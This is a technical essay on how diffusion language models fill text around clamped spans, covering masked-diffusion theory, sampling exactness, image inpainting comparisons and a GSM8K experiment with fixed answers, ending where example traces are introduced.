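# How text adapts to fixed spans in diffusion language models

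## What is a fixed span, and what would it mean for the text around it to adapt?

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blank (masked) positions, called the canvas, and fills them with words or pieces of words (tokens) over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. Most other language models are autoregressive: they write one token at a time from left to right, and each token depends only on the tokens before it. With a diffusion model, a user can put part of the text in place first, such as a closing sentence, the answer to a sum or a row of headings, and let the model write the rest around it. The part that is held in place is called a fixed span.

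It is less obvious how the rest of the text responds. If a story's last line is fixed, the earlier text ought to prepare for it, but the model could also generate a story that connects to that line only in the few words before it. The way these models learn gives some reason to expect preparation but doesn't guarantee it.

### Learning from random blanks

Nearly all the evidence concerns masked diffusion language models, which learn to restore randomly masked tokens. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA-8B, a model of this kind with about eight billion parameters and a typical recipe.

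Each training step takes a text $x_0$ of $L$ tokens and draws a number $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1. It then masks every token independently with probability $t$, so one draw may hide a tenth of the text and the next nearly all of it. The network receives the damaged text $x_t$ and outputs, for all masked positions at once, a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training lowers the loss

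$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in B} -\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t)\right].$$

The sum runs over $B$, the set of masked positions in $x_t$, and $\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t)$ is the log-probability the network assigns to the true token at position $i$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training texts, values of $t$ and random maskings. A text masked at level $t$ has about $tL$ blanks, so dividing by $t$ stops heavily masked texts from dominating the loss. The loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of whole texts. Older masked models such as BERT hide a fixed share of each text and are mainly used to analyse text. Here the share varies up to 1, so the trained network can start generating from a fully masked text.

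LLaDA's network is a Transformer, the architecture of most language models, which passes information between positions through attention. Autoregressive models block attention to later positions, but LLaDA allows it, so the prediction at position 10 can draw on a visible token at position 200 as well as one at position 9. Nie and colleagues also point out that the loss is equivalent to an average over every possible order of predicting the tokens one by one, so ordinary training includes predicting a beginning from an ending.

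This case is rare in training, though, because random masking scatters the visible tokens and will almost never leave a closing paragraph intact with everything before it masked. The network has to generalise to it. LLaDA did train on intact beginnings in a second stage, supervised fine-tuning, which used 4.5 million prompt-response pairs and masked only the responses. Its training has no corresponding stage for endings.

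### The denoising loop, and where clamping enters

Generation runs the masking backwards. The user chooses a response length $L$ and a number of steps $N$, and LLaDA's sampler proceeds as follows.

1. Write the prompt, append $L$ masks, and set the clock $t$ to 1.
2. Run the network on the whole canvas to get probabilities for every masked position.
3. At each masked position, take the most probable token as a provisional choice and record its probability as its confidence.
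4. Move the clock from $t$ to $s = t - 1/N$. Put masks back over a share $s/t$ of the provisional tokens and leave the others standing.
5. Carry every token that was already visible forward unchanged.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when $t$ reaches 0 and no masks remain.

With 12 masks and 4 steps, the first round masks three quarters of the positions again and keeps 3 tokens. The second round masks two thirds of the remaining 9 again and keeps 3 more, and so on until no masks are left. The sampler never revises a token it has kept. In theory, it should choose which tokens to mask again at random, but LLaDA usually chooses the least confident ones.

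Clamping enters at step 1. The experimenter writes chosen tokens into chosen positions of the response instead of masks, and step 5 keeps them there. No retraining or extra machinery is necessary, because the reverse process already gives probability 1 to a visible token staying as it is. (Whether the finished text is then a correct sample of what the model would write given those tokens is a separate, mathematical matter.)

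The network's input does not show whether the user fixed a token or the sampler committed it at an earlier step. Each committed token therefore acts as a fixed span for all later steps, and the network conditions on its own early mistakes in the same way as on text the user deliberately fixed.

*Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) uses a layout with a block of masks for the reasoning, a fixed marker such as "The answer is:", and a second block of masks for the answer. When only the marker is fixed, the model has to fill in both the reasoning and the answer. To make the model produce reasoning for a given answer, the experimenter only has to write that answer into the second block.

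An autoregressive model has no slot for such a conclusion. It defines the probability of a text as

$$p_\theta(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x^i\mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1}),$$

and the factor for token $i$ contains nothing that comes after it. Horvitz and colleagues call sampling the reasoning given a later answer intractable for these models, short of heavy prompt engineering or a second model trained to work from answer hints. A user can of course state the ending in the prompt, and a capable autoregressive model may well write towards it. But the ending is then a piece of information at the front. The model has to produce the sentence again when it gets there, and the sampler does not hold it to the wording or the place. Fill-in-the-middle training, a common technique for code models, works on the same principle by moving the text after the gap into the prompt. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026),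 in *Predict, Don't Iterate*, describe this as indirect access to the suffix, the fixed text on the right of a gap. The fair comparison in any experiment is thus between an ending in its place on the canvas and the same ending in the prompt, since an autoregressive model without either has no chance of adapting.

In infilling, where the text on both sides of a gap is fixed, the experimenter must choose the number of masks before the model writes anything. Xu and colleagues give an example in which one person has 13 books, another has 23, and the model must complete "We have ... books". LLaDA's vocabulary splits 36 into two tokens, and given two masks, the model writes 36. They then left a single mask but numbered the positions as though there were room for two. The model wrote "3" when the missing position was to the right of the mask and "6" when it was to the left. In a code example from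 the same work, only a gap of the right length produced a correct program. A clumsy join between generated and fixed text may therefore come from a gap of the wrong size and reveal little about how the model uses the fixed text.

### Any-order and block decoding

Step 4 of the loop can use different policies for choosing which positions to commit first. Any-order decoding lets the sampler commit positions anywhere on the canvas, usually those where the model is most confident, so the order of commitment can differ sharply from reading order. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, measured this on arithmetic problems of graded difficulty, with a canvas of 256 positions and 256 steps. LLaDA committed the answer by about step 10 on average for problems of the form $X+Y+Z$, but at step 203 on average for $(X-Y\times Z)\times W$. When they forced the same model to decode strictly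 from left to right, the averages stayed between 10 and 14. The confidence rule caused the delay, since the model gave harder answers lower probabilities and the sampler therefore committed easier tokens first. Even with the delay, the model answered only one of the hardest problems correctly.

Block decoding divides the canvas into blocks and completes them from left to right, filling the positions within each block in any order. Nie and colleagues use it for the instruction-tuned LLaDA under the name semi-autoregressive remasking. A fixed ending in the last block is visible to the network even while the first block is being filled, because attention covers the whole canvas. Under any-order decoding, predictions for the positions just before the ending may reach high confidence and be committed early, so the text can grow backwards from the ending. Block decoding prevents this until all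 the earlier blocks are complete.

In practice, models do not always make full use of this freedom. On GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics word problems, Horvitz and colleagues found that any-order methods (with or without blocks) either committed nearly half of the tokens in left-to-right order or did worse than plain left-to-right sampling. They also saw the model commit a wrong answer before writing a justification for it.

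### LLaDA, Dream and the newer models

LLaDA-8B was trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, whereas Dream-7B, the other model that recurs in the experiments, was adapted from an autoregressive model. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and continued with masked training on 580 billion tokens. To ease the transition, they kept the autoregressive arrangement in which the internal state at position $i$ predicts the token at position $i+1$. They also changed the loss to give more weight to masked tokens near visible ones than to those far from any visible text. We cannot tell from this weighting alone how far the influence of a fixed ending reaches. Ye and colleagues list among Dream's abilities infilling that leads to an exact closing sentence, but they support this with demonstrations and report no score for it.

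When Yu and colleagues asked for the answer before the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell in relative terms by about 4 percent for LLaDA, 46 percent for Dream and 67 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. They suggest that Dream has kept some of the dependence on order of its parent model, Qwen2.5-7B. This is plausible, but the two diffusion models also differ in training data and fine-tuning, so a result from one of them may not hold for diffusion models in general.

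LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B both date from 2025, but most of the known experiments on fixed spans still use them, probably because clamping requires control over the denoising loop, which open models allow. *DiffRetriever* (2026), a study of document search from May 2026, uses the same pair. The leading diffusion language model of late 2026 appears to be Inception's Mercury 3. In *Diffusion at Scale*, Inception describes it as more than 40 times larger than the first Mercury, running at over 1,000 tokens a second and ahead of GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks. Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, notes that these benchmarks are self-reported. Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, places the model level with the low and middle tiers of OpenAI and Anthropic, not with their best. Among research models, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in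 *LLaDA2.0*, took the LLaDA line to 100 billion parameters. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, kept LLaDA's size and objective but trained on 12 trillion tokens. They report that their tuned model, iLLaDA, scores 89.0 percent on GSM8K, against 77.5 for LLaDA and 81.0 for Dream. iLLaDA also generates text differently. It appends a new block of masks each time it finishes the last one, so there is nowhere to put a fixed ending unless the experimenter lays out the later blocks in advance. Findings on the two older models may carry over to such systems, but hardly anyone has checked.

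### Fit, support and soundness

Suppose a baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and then sells 9 rolls. How many are left? An experimenter fixes the last line of the response, "The answer is 15", and leaves the lines above it open. Here is one way to fill them:

> We need to know how many rolls the baker made, and then how many remained after the sales.

This text fits the last line in topic, grammar and tone. It would fit "The answer is 14" or "The answer is 400" equally well, because nothing in it is relevant to the number.

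> Each tray holds 6 rolls and the baker sold 9, so the number left is 6 + 9 = 15.

Here the text supports the fixed line, in that a reader who accepts the reasoning arrives at 15. The equation is correct, but the text falsely claims that adding the rolls sold to the rolls on one tray gives the rolls left over. A program that checked only the arithmetic would not detect this error.

> Four trays of 6 rolls make 24 rolls. The baker sells 9, and 24 − 9 = 15.

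This version is sound, in the sense that every step is true and the steps support the fixed line. The first completion also contains no false statements, but it is not sound because it gives no reason to believe the answer.

The three levels call for different measurements. Final-answer accuracy, the usual score for a mathematics problem, is useless here because the experimenter supplied the answer, so it will always match. Scores built from a model's own probabilities are more useful. For example, Xu and colleagues choose between candidate fillings by giving equal weight to two averages, one measuring how probable the filling is and the other how probable selected tokens of the suffix are after it. Such a score rewards fit, and it can reward support where good reasoning makes the suffix more likely. But it doesn't establish that the steps are true, so someone still has to check the reasoning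 itself.

Suppose the fixed last line gives a wrong answer, such as "The answer is 16". Text that fits this line is as easy to write as before, and text that supports it is still possible. But no sound derivation exists, because any chain of steps from the baker's trays to 16 must contain an error. A model that adapts more thoroughly to the fixed line may therefore write worse mathematics.

Sound reasoning above a correct fixed answer is weak evidence that the answer influenced it, because a model that can solve the problem would write much the same lines with the answer still masked. Testing for influence requires changing only the fixed span, with the prompt, sampler and gap length kept the same, and comparing where the rest of the text changes. If replacing 15 with 16 alters only a few words just before the last line, the span has affected only the wording next to it, whereas a change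 to the multiplication two lines further up would show that it has affected the content. The central question about fixed spans is which of these happens, and under what conditions.

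## Does holding tokens fixed produce correct samples of the surrounding text?

Clamping guarantees that the chosen tokens appear in the finished text, but not that the surrounding text is sampled correctly. Whether it is depends partly on the kind of noise the model learned to remove.

Let $F$ be the fixed positions, $a$ the tokens in them and $R$ the open positions. Imagine collecting every text that could follow the prompt, in proportion to how often it occurs, and keeping only those that happen to have $a$ in the positions $F$. A sampler is correct if it produces each filling of the open positions as often as that filling occurs in the remaining collection. This frequency is the conditional probability $p(x_R\mid x_F=a)$, and Bayes' rule splits it into two factors:

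$$p(x_R\mid x_F=a)\;\propto\;p(x_R)\;p(x_F=a\mid x_R).$$

The probability of the surrounding text given a fixed span is proportional to the probability of that text by itself times the probability of the span given the text. If the fixed span is an ending, a sampler that leaves out the second factor produces ordinary text followed by the ending, whether or not they fit. Correct sampling gives more weight to drafts that make the ending likely, and this affects choices many sentences earlier.

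Correct samples therefore support a fixed ending about as well as real texts support their own endings, but their reasoning can still be wrong. If the last line of the baker problem is "The answer is 16", most of the texts left in the collection contain a mistake, and a correct sampler reproduces such mistakes.

### Why clamping is exact in an ideal masked model

Masking either leaves a token untouched or removes it, so a visible token on a partly masked canvas is always the token of the clean text. Masking also picks positions without regard to the words in them. Suppose it hides each of $L$ tokens with probability $t$. The probability of a canvas on which exactly the positions $U$ are visible, with tokens $x_U$, is then

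$$P_t(x_U)=(1-t)^{|U|}\,t^{\,L-|U|}\,p(x_U),$$

where $p(x_U)$ is the probability that a clean text has those tokens in those places. Now take the same canvas with one more visible position, $i$, and divide its probability by the first:

$$\frac{P_t(x_U,x^i)}{P_t(x_U)}=\frac{1-t}{t}\;p(x^i\mid x_U).$$

*Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (Ou, Nie and colleagues, 2024) proved this result for general noise schedules. Some earlier discrete diffusion models trained their networks to estimate the ratio on the left separately for every noise level. On the right-hand side, the noise level contributes only a factor that is known in advance, so the network only has to learn the probability of a clean token given the visible clean tokens. Ou and colleagues therefore dropped the noise level from the network's input.

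A canvas with clamped tokens is just one more set of visible clean tokens, so the ideal network's output on it is already the right conditional probability. To fill the open positions $r_1,\dots,r_m$, the sampler draws a token for $r_1$, writes it onto the canvas, runs the network again, draws a token for $r_2$, and so on. The probability of the whole filling is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{m}p\big(x^{r_k}\mid x_F=a,\;x^{r_1},\dots,x^{r_{k-1}}\big)=p(x_R\mid x_F=a),$$

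by the chain rule of probability. The sampler never has to work out how likely the ending is after a given draft, because the conditional probabilities already include that information.

For example, a sampler might hold the words "is a city in the USA" fixed and fill two open positions before them. Suppose every word is one token and only "New York" and "Los Angeles" can fill the gap, each with probability 1/2. The network gives "New" and "Los" probability 1/2 each for the first position. If the sampler draws "New", the next run of the network gives "York" probability 1 for the second. Each city therefore appears with the correct probability of 1/2.

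Filling the second position first gives the same result, because the chain rule holds for every order. An ideal model therefore produces the same distribution of texts whether it fills the gap left to right, backwards from the ending or block by block. A real model departs from this ideal if its distribution changes with the order.

The proof makes three assumptions that often fail in practice: the network's probabilities are the true ones, the sampler fills one position each time the network runs, and it draws each token at random according to those probabilities.

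### Models that add noise to every position

The argument that holding tokens fixed produces correct samples depends on masking. Image diffusion models add Gaussian noise (random amounts drawn from a bell curve) to every pixel, so every pixel stays noisy until the last step. If a user wants to keep part of a photograph and regenerate the rest, the mix of clean and noisy pixels is unlike the model's usual input.

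The usual workaround is the replacement method, in which the sampler overwrites the known region with the known content after every denoising step. Albergo, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) distinguish two versions in *Stochastic Interpolants with Data-Dependent Couplings*. One inserts the clean known values, which puts a clean patch in a noisy image. The other first adds noise to those values at the current level, so that the whole image looks equally noisy.

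*RePaint* (Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues, 2022) started from the noisy version and used a model trained to generate whole images to fill holes of arbitrary shape. The filled regions matched the rest of the image only in type of content. In one example, the model filled a hole in a picture of a dog with a furry texture that matched the dog's hair but made no sense as part of the dog. In the terms used for text, the filling had fit but lacked support.

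They give two reasons. The sampler draws the noisy copy of the known region without taking into account what the model has generated beside it, so each step brings back a mismatch that the model was smoothing out. Each step can also change less as the noise declines, so by the time a mistake is obvious, the model can no longer correct it.

A better network would not remove the error. *Diffusion probabilistic modeling of protein backbones in 3D for the motif-scaffolding problem* (2022) proves this for the task of building a protein around a fixed fragment. Let $M$ be the known part, $S$ the rest, and $x^{(t)}$ the canvas at noise level $t$, with $x^{(0)}$ clean. Even if the model has learned the denoising process perfectly, the distribution of whole sampling runs differs from the correct one by

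$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big[\,q\big(x_S^{(t)}\mid x^{(t+1)},x_M^{(0)}\big)\;\Big\|\;q\big(x_S^{(t)}\mid x^{(t+1)}\big)\Big].$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. In each term, the first distribution uses the clean known part. The second, which the replacement method samples from, uses only the noisy copy in $x^{(t+1)}$. The sum measures the total error from using the noisy copy instead of the clean part.

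The same work calculates a simple case in which both parts are single numbers with correlation $\rho$. Each term is then at least $-\tfrac12\big(\log(1-u)+u\big)$ with $u=\beta\bar\alpha\rho^2$, where $\beta$ is the noise that one step adds and $\bar\alpha$ measures how much of the original signal remains. The bound is zero if the two parts are uncorrelated and grows with their correlation, so the replacement method is least reliable when the known part should most influence the rest.

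On a clamped masked canvas, the corresponding terms are zero. The canvas already contains the clean values of the fixed tokens, so conditioning on them again adds no information, and the two distributions are identical. Using the noisy replacement method here would be a mistake, because it would mask parts of the fixed ending at random and reveal them gradually. The sampler would then commit its first tokens while most of the ending was hidden, and it could not change them later.

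### How RePaint repairs the mismatch

Lugmayr and colleagues kept the replacement step and added a loop around it:

1. Denoise the image by one step and write in the known region.
2. Add noise to the combined image, which returns it to the previous noise level.
3. Denoise it again, and repeat several times before moving on.

Some information about the known region survives the added noise in the generated part around it, so the next pass starts with the two regions already more consistent. The final version uses 250 noise levels and goes back ten levels at a time, with ten rounds of resampling, which is about where the benefit levelled off. The paper argues that using more and smaller denoising steps is a different remedy, because it never lets the two regions settle at the same noise level.

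RePaint supports the loop with experiments in which people saw pairs of completed images and chose the one that looked more realistic. It beat the competing methods for at least five of six hole shapes. Realism is a test of fit and, for a face or a dog, probably of some support, but it doesn't show that the fillings occur with the correct frequencies.

There is a theoretical reason to expect repetition to help. *Briding Diffusion Posterior Sampling and Monte Carlo methods* (2025), a survey, describes a Gibbs sampler, a standard technique that here alternates between drawing the canvas at one noise level and drawing it at the next, each given the current value of the other. RePaint's loop alternates in the same way, but its denoising step draws from the unconstrained model and then overwrites the known region, whereas an exact Gibbs step would draw from the model with the constraint included.

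Another repair generates many candidate images in parallel, weights each by how well it matches the known part, and replaces low-weight candidates with copies of high-weight ones. *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* (2023) develops a version whose approximation error disappears as the number of candidates grows. The survey notes that in high dimensions a few candidates often take nearly all the weight, and the number needed can grow dramatically. An ideal masked model samples correctly around fixed tokens without any of these corrections.

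### Clamping on a canvas of random tokens

Some text models are closer to the image case. DiffusionGemma-26B, a diffusion language model from Google DeepMind, was trained on texts in which random vocabulary tokens replaced some of the original tokens, with no mask symbol marking the replacements. During generation, each step puts new random tokens into the positions that the sampler has not yet accepted.

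In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models for Interactive Radiology Report Drafting*, Van Puyvelde, Gulluk and colleagues (2026) clamped text on this canvas so that a radiologist could fix parts of a report and have the model write the rest. Their sampler writes in the fixed tokens before each denoising step so that the model conditions on them, and again afterwards because the step may have overwritten them with noise. They state that this samples the conditional distribution directly but do not prove it, and the proof for masked models does not apply here.

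On a masked canvas, a visible token is certainly clean. On this canvas, every token may be noise, and nothing in the clamp marks the fixed ones as reliable. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the tokens is still original, the vocabulary has $V$ entries, and a word $w$ has frequency $p(w)$ in ordinary text. Leaving context aside, the probability that a visible $w$ is original is

$$\frac{\alpha\,p(w)}{\alpha\,p(w)+(1-\alpha)/V}.$$

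With $\alpha=0.1$ and $V=100{,}000$, a word that makes up one percent of ordinary text is original with probability 0.99. For a word that occurs once in a million tokens, the probability is about 0.01. An ideal network would therefore mostly ignore a single rare word in the early steps, even though the user fixed it. It should give more weight to a whole fixed sentence, because ten words that make sense together are very unlikely to be random draws. The sampler can also revise what it wrote in the early steps. How much error remains is an open question, and the amount probably differs between a fixed name and a fixed paragraph.

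Van Puyvelde and colleagues tested whether the fixed text has an effect. They removed one sentence near the middle of each of 249 chest X-ray reports and had the model restore it, once with the text on both sides held fixed and once with only the text on the left. They ran the same test on Gemma-4-26B, an autoregressive model of the same size and family, which received the right-hand text in its prompt. A language model judged whether each filling had the same meaning as the removed sentence, and token-F1 measured their word overlap.

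| Model and score | Left side only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma, same meaning | 15.7% | 28.5% |
| Gemma-4, same meaning | 27.3% | 25.7% |
| DiffusionGemma, word overlap | 0.211 | 0.320 |
| Gemma-4, word overlap | 0.244 | 0.275 |

The right-hand text clearly helped the diffusion model, while neither change for Gemma-4 was statistically significant. But the diffusion model started from a much lower score, and with both sides clamped it restored the meaning only slightly more often than Gemma-4 did from the left side alone. Two of the diffusion model's four left-only fillings in the paper break off mid-sentence, so part of its gain may come from the right-hand text showing where the sentence has to end.

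The reports also make the task easier because their closing summaries often repeat earlier findings. In one printed example, the missing sentence describes minimal pulmonary vascular congestion, and the text after the gap mentions "possible mild vascular congestion". The model wrote that there was mild pulmonary vascular congestion. The later text did affect the filling, but the model had to do little more than copy it. The experiment compares each filling with one reference sentence, so it cannot show whether the sampler produces the possible fillings in the right proportions.

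### Filling several positions at once

Even a perfect masked model produces inexact samples when the sampler fills several positions in one run of the network, because the network outputs a separate probability distribution for each open position and no information about which tokens belong together.

In the city example, "New" and "Los" each have probability one half in the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" each have one half in the second. If the sampler draws both words in the same run, the four combinations are equally likely. The output is "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time.

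Uziel, Belhasin and colleagues (2026), in *CRoCoDiL*, measure this loss with the total correlation of the open positions. Write $v$ for the visible tokens and $q$ for the true probabilities. Then

$$C=\sum_{x_R}q(x_R\mid v)\,\log_2\frac{q(x_R\mid v)}{\prod_{i\in R}q(x^i\mid v)}.$$

The numerator is the true probability of a complete filling, and the denominator is the probability that independent draws produce it. For each real city, the numerator is 1/2 and the denominator is 1/4, so the logarithm is 1 and the average is 1 bit. Equivalently, $C$ is the sum of the uncertainties of the separate positions minus the uncertainty of the complete filling. Each word alone has 1 bit of uncertainty, and so does the pair, because the first word determines the second. This gives $C = 1+1-1 = 1$ bit.

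The loss grows when one decision affects many places. If a character has one of two equally likely names and the name occurs ten times in the open text, drawing each occurrence independently loses 9 bits and produces the same name throughout once in 512 attempts on average.

A fixed span can also create dependence between other positions. In the text "The first die shows _, the second shows _, and the total is _," the two dice are independent when all three positions are open, so the sampler can fill both at once. If the total is fixed at 7, each die may still show any number from 1 to 6, but the second number must be 7 minus the first. Independent draws satisfy this one time in six, a loss of about 2.6 bits, while filling the dice one after the other satisfies it every time. Fixing the answer to a calculation also makes its inputs depend on each other, so a sampler that works well on open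 text may do worse when the result is fixed.

In *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found signs of the problem in LLaDA-8B. They asked the instruction-tuned model whether brain cells can move, appended 128 masks and examined the predictions from a single run. The model gave "brain" appreciable probability at two neighbouring positions, so sampling both at the same time could produce "brain brain", even though each prediction was reasonable by itself.

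The obvious remedy is to fill one position per run, but setting the number of steps equal to the number of tokens does not always achieve that. Ou and colleagues analyse a sampler in which each position opens at a random step. With $n$ steps and $l$ open positions, the expected number of steps at which anything changes is

$$n\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac1n\right)^{l}\right).$$

With 256 positions and 256 steps, only about 162 steps fill any positions, so many of them fill two or more together. With 2,560 steps, the number rises to about 244. The extra steps add little computation in this design, because the network's output depends only on the canvas and the sampler can reuse it until a token changes. LLaDA's usual sampler avoids filling several positions together by committing a set number of tokens per step, which is exactly one if the number of steps equals the number of open positions.

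As a different remedy, Uziel and colleagues give LLaDA a numerical summary of the whole intended text as an extra input. If the summary determines which city the text is about, the positions no longer depend on one another, and filling them together does no harm. In their experiments, this made generation more than ten times faster at comparable quality, but they tested it only on text generated without a prompt or any fixed part.

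### Choosing the most confident token

LLaDA usually commits its most probable tokens first. This rule determines both which position to fill and which token to put there, and these two choices have different effects.

Choosing the next position by confidence still gives the right distribution if the sampler then draws the token at random from the correct probabilities. The same is true of any rule that depends only on the visible tokens, because the rule only selects one of the many valid orders for applying the chain rule.

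Sampling becomes biased when the choice of which position to fill depends on the token drawn. Suppose two open positions are independent. At the first, token A has probability 0.9 and token B has 0.1. At the second, the two possible tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. A sampler draws a provisional token for each position, keeps the one with the higher probability and redraws the other. If it draws B at the first position, B always has the lower probability, so the sampler redraws it. B therefore appears in the final text only if it is drawn twice, which happens in 1 percent of runs instead of the correct 10 percent. This bias makes unusual openings too rare, even when they lead naturally to the fixed ending.

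Always taking the most probable token removes all randomness and can produce improbable text. Suppose the two words before "is a city in the USA" are "New York" with probability 0.4, and "Los Angeles" or "Los Altos" with probability 0.3 each. The most likely first word is "Los", at 0.6, and the most likely second word is "York", at 0.4. Filling both positions at once gives "Los York", which has probability zero. Starting with the position whose top token has the highest probability gives "Los", followed by "Angeles" or "Altos". Both are real cities, but the sampler never produces "New York", the most probable filling.

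Jin and colleagues note that large masked models often rely on one token per run, or on very low temperatures that nearly always select the top token, to keep the output coherent. Taking the top token is reasonable if the aim is one good answer, but it distorts measurements of how strongly a fixed span affects the text. If a new ending raises the probability of a certain opening from 0.55 to 0.95, the top choice stays the same and the ending appears to have no effect. But a change from 0.49 to 0.51 can flip the opening and everything after it. Experiments that measure this influence should therefore draw many samples or compare the probabilities directly.

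The confidence rule also affects where the text begins to form. In the brain-cell example, predictions were sharp and relevant at positions next to the prompt. About a dozen positions further on, they drifted towards common words such as "the", punctuation and the end-of-text marker. Jin and colleagues saw the same pattern across 100 prompts. They didn't fix any endings, but if positions near a fixed ending behave like those near a prompt, any-order decoding will tend to fill in text backwards from the ending.

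### Learned conditionals that disagree

A trained network only approximates the true conditional probabilities, and its predictions may be inconsistent with one another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Tractable Transformers for Flexible Conditional Generation*, show this with SEDD, a small diffusion language model. They calculated the log-probability of "The cat is cute" by adding up SEDD's predictions word by word. The total was −29.98 in reading order and −33.38 in reverse. If these are natural logarithms, the sentence is about 30 times as probable in reading order as in reverse. They repeated the calculation for 2,000 five-token sequences in every possible order and found that such gaps were common.

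In a model like this, each filling order defines its own distribution over the text before a given ending. An experiment that measures how the text responds to a fixed span therefore partly measures the effect of the filling order.

Liu and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the number of different sets of visible positions that a network has to predict from. A text of 128 tokens has $2^{128}$ such sets, and training covers a tiny fraction of them. They tested how well models generalise to particular sets by measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each position (lower is better).

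On whole texts of 1,024 tokens from WikiText103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, SEDD had a perplexity of 40.6, MDLM, another small diffusion model, had 37.0, and the autoregressive GPT-2 had 41.6. Liu and colleagues then gave all three models the beginning of a 128-token text and measured perplexity on the rest. Both diffusion models did worse than GPT-2, and their perplexity rose further above their own earlier scores as the given beginning grew longer. More context should make the remaining words easier to predict, so this suggests that the diffusion models don't use the visible text properly. The comparison also favors GPT-2, because continuing a beginning is the only task it is trained for.

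For gaps elsewhere in the text, they compared the diffusion models with their own design, Tracformer, which processes the text before and after each position separately and at several ranges. The perplexities below are for WikiText103 and for 1BW, a large set of news sentences.

| Masked part of the text | Tracformer, WikiText103 | SEDD, WikiText103 | MDLM, WikiText103 | Tracformer, 1BW | SEDD, 1BW | MDLM, 1BW |
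|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two short gaps (20–30% and 40–60%) | 24.3 | 28.3 | 23.0 | 31.8 | 38.8 | 39.0 |
| Middle half | 29.4 | 37.8 | 30.4 | 42.0 | 53.7 | 55.2 |
| First and last quarters | 37.7 | 46.7 | 40.1 | 49.1 | 67.0 | 66.2 |
| All but the first and last tenths | 33.9 | 44.9 | 36.7 | 44.0 | 58.0 | 59.1 |

Tracformer has the lowest perplexity except on the two short gaps in WikiText103, where MDLM does better. Its lead over MDLM is small on WikiText103 and large on 1BW. Masking the first and last quarters hides as many tokens as masking the middle half but gives higher perplexity for all three models. This is unsurprising, because a missing opening has text on only one side, while a gap in the middle has text on both. Generating an opening that leads to a fixed ending is therefore likely to be harder than filling a middle gap of the same size.

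The table doesn't isolate the cause of the diffusion models' weakness, because Tracformer trained on texts with whole stretches missing, much like the test gaps, whereas SEDD and MDLM trained on scattered blanks. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Tracformer and two BERT-style networks on the same kinds of gap. Tracformer did better at every gap size, so the architecture accounts for some of the difference. The training gaps also mattered. When they trained Tracformer and the text-filling model BART with half of each text missing, both did best near that proportion and got worse as the test proportion moved away from it, with BART declining more steeply.

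This is a concern for fixed endings, which are rare in training with random masks. However, SEDD and MDLM have 169 million parameters each, and LLaDA-8B has nearly fifty times as many. Its greater size and training data may have made its conditionals more consistent. To test this, one could fix an ending, use LLaDA to score a finished text before it in several filling orders, and measure how much the totals differ.

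## If the correct answer is fixed in advance, does the reasoning change to reach it?

In the most direct experiment so far, fixing the correct answer led a model to produce acceptable reasoning for a little under half of the problems it had previously answered incorrectly. Horvitz and colleagues gave the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA. Choosing its most probable tokens, the model answered 1,419 incorrectly. For each of these, they wrote the correct answer into the answer block and let the model fill in the reasoning block above it. Reasoning sampled this way, with both the question and the final answer fixed, is called a posterior trace.

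The sampler could commit tokens at any position, and several at once where the model was nearly certain of each. The traces are therefore only approximate samples of the model's reasoning given the answer.

Two models graded the traces. GPT-4o received the question, the trace and the reference answer, with instructions to award a point only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. The other was a process reward model, a network trained to score the individual steps of a solution. Horvitz and colleagues also generated traces for the same problems with LLaDA-8B-Base, the model before instruction tuning.

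| Model that wrote the trace | GPT-4o | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| LLaDA-8B-Base | 0.36 | 0.31 |

Every trace ended in the right answer because that answer was fixed in advance, so the scores reflect the reasoning. GPT-4o judged the instruct model's reasoning correct for about 610 problems and flawed for about 810.

The fixed answer probably doesn't account for all 610. A model that fails a problem once may solve it on a second attempt with a different sampler, and the base model may never have failed some of these problems. Horvitz and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to sample again with the answer still masked.

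STaR, a training method from 2022, gives a model the answer as a hint in the prompt and asks for the reasoning. The paper compares this kind of hint with fixing the answer in place. On 1,000 of the failed problems, GPT-4o accepted 37.0 percent of the instruct model's traces with the hint and 44.1 percent with the fixed answer. For the base model, the figures were 13.5 and 33.9 percent.

This comparison is between an ending on the canvas and the same ending in the prompt, within one model. The instruct model's gap of 7.1 points is about three standard errors if we treat the two sets of grades as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The base model's much larger gap is harder to interpret, because a model without instruction tuning may be unable to use a hint, whereas a clamped answer requires no instruction. A hinted model also has to write the final answer itself, and some of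 its failures may come from getting that line wrong. The instruct model gives the better estimate of the effect of the answer's position, which is modest in that model.

### Four traces, line by line

Horvitz and colleagues print two posterior traces that they count as correct and two that they count as incorrect.

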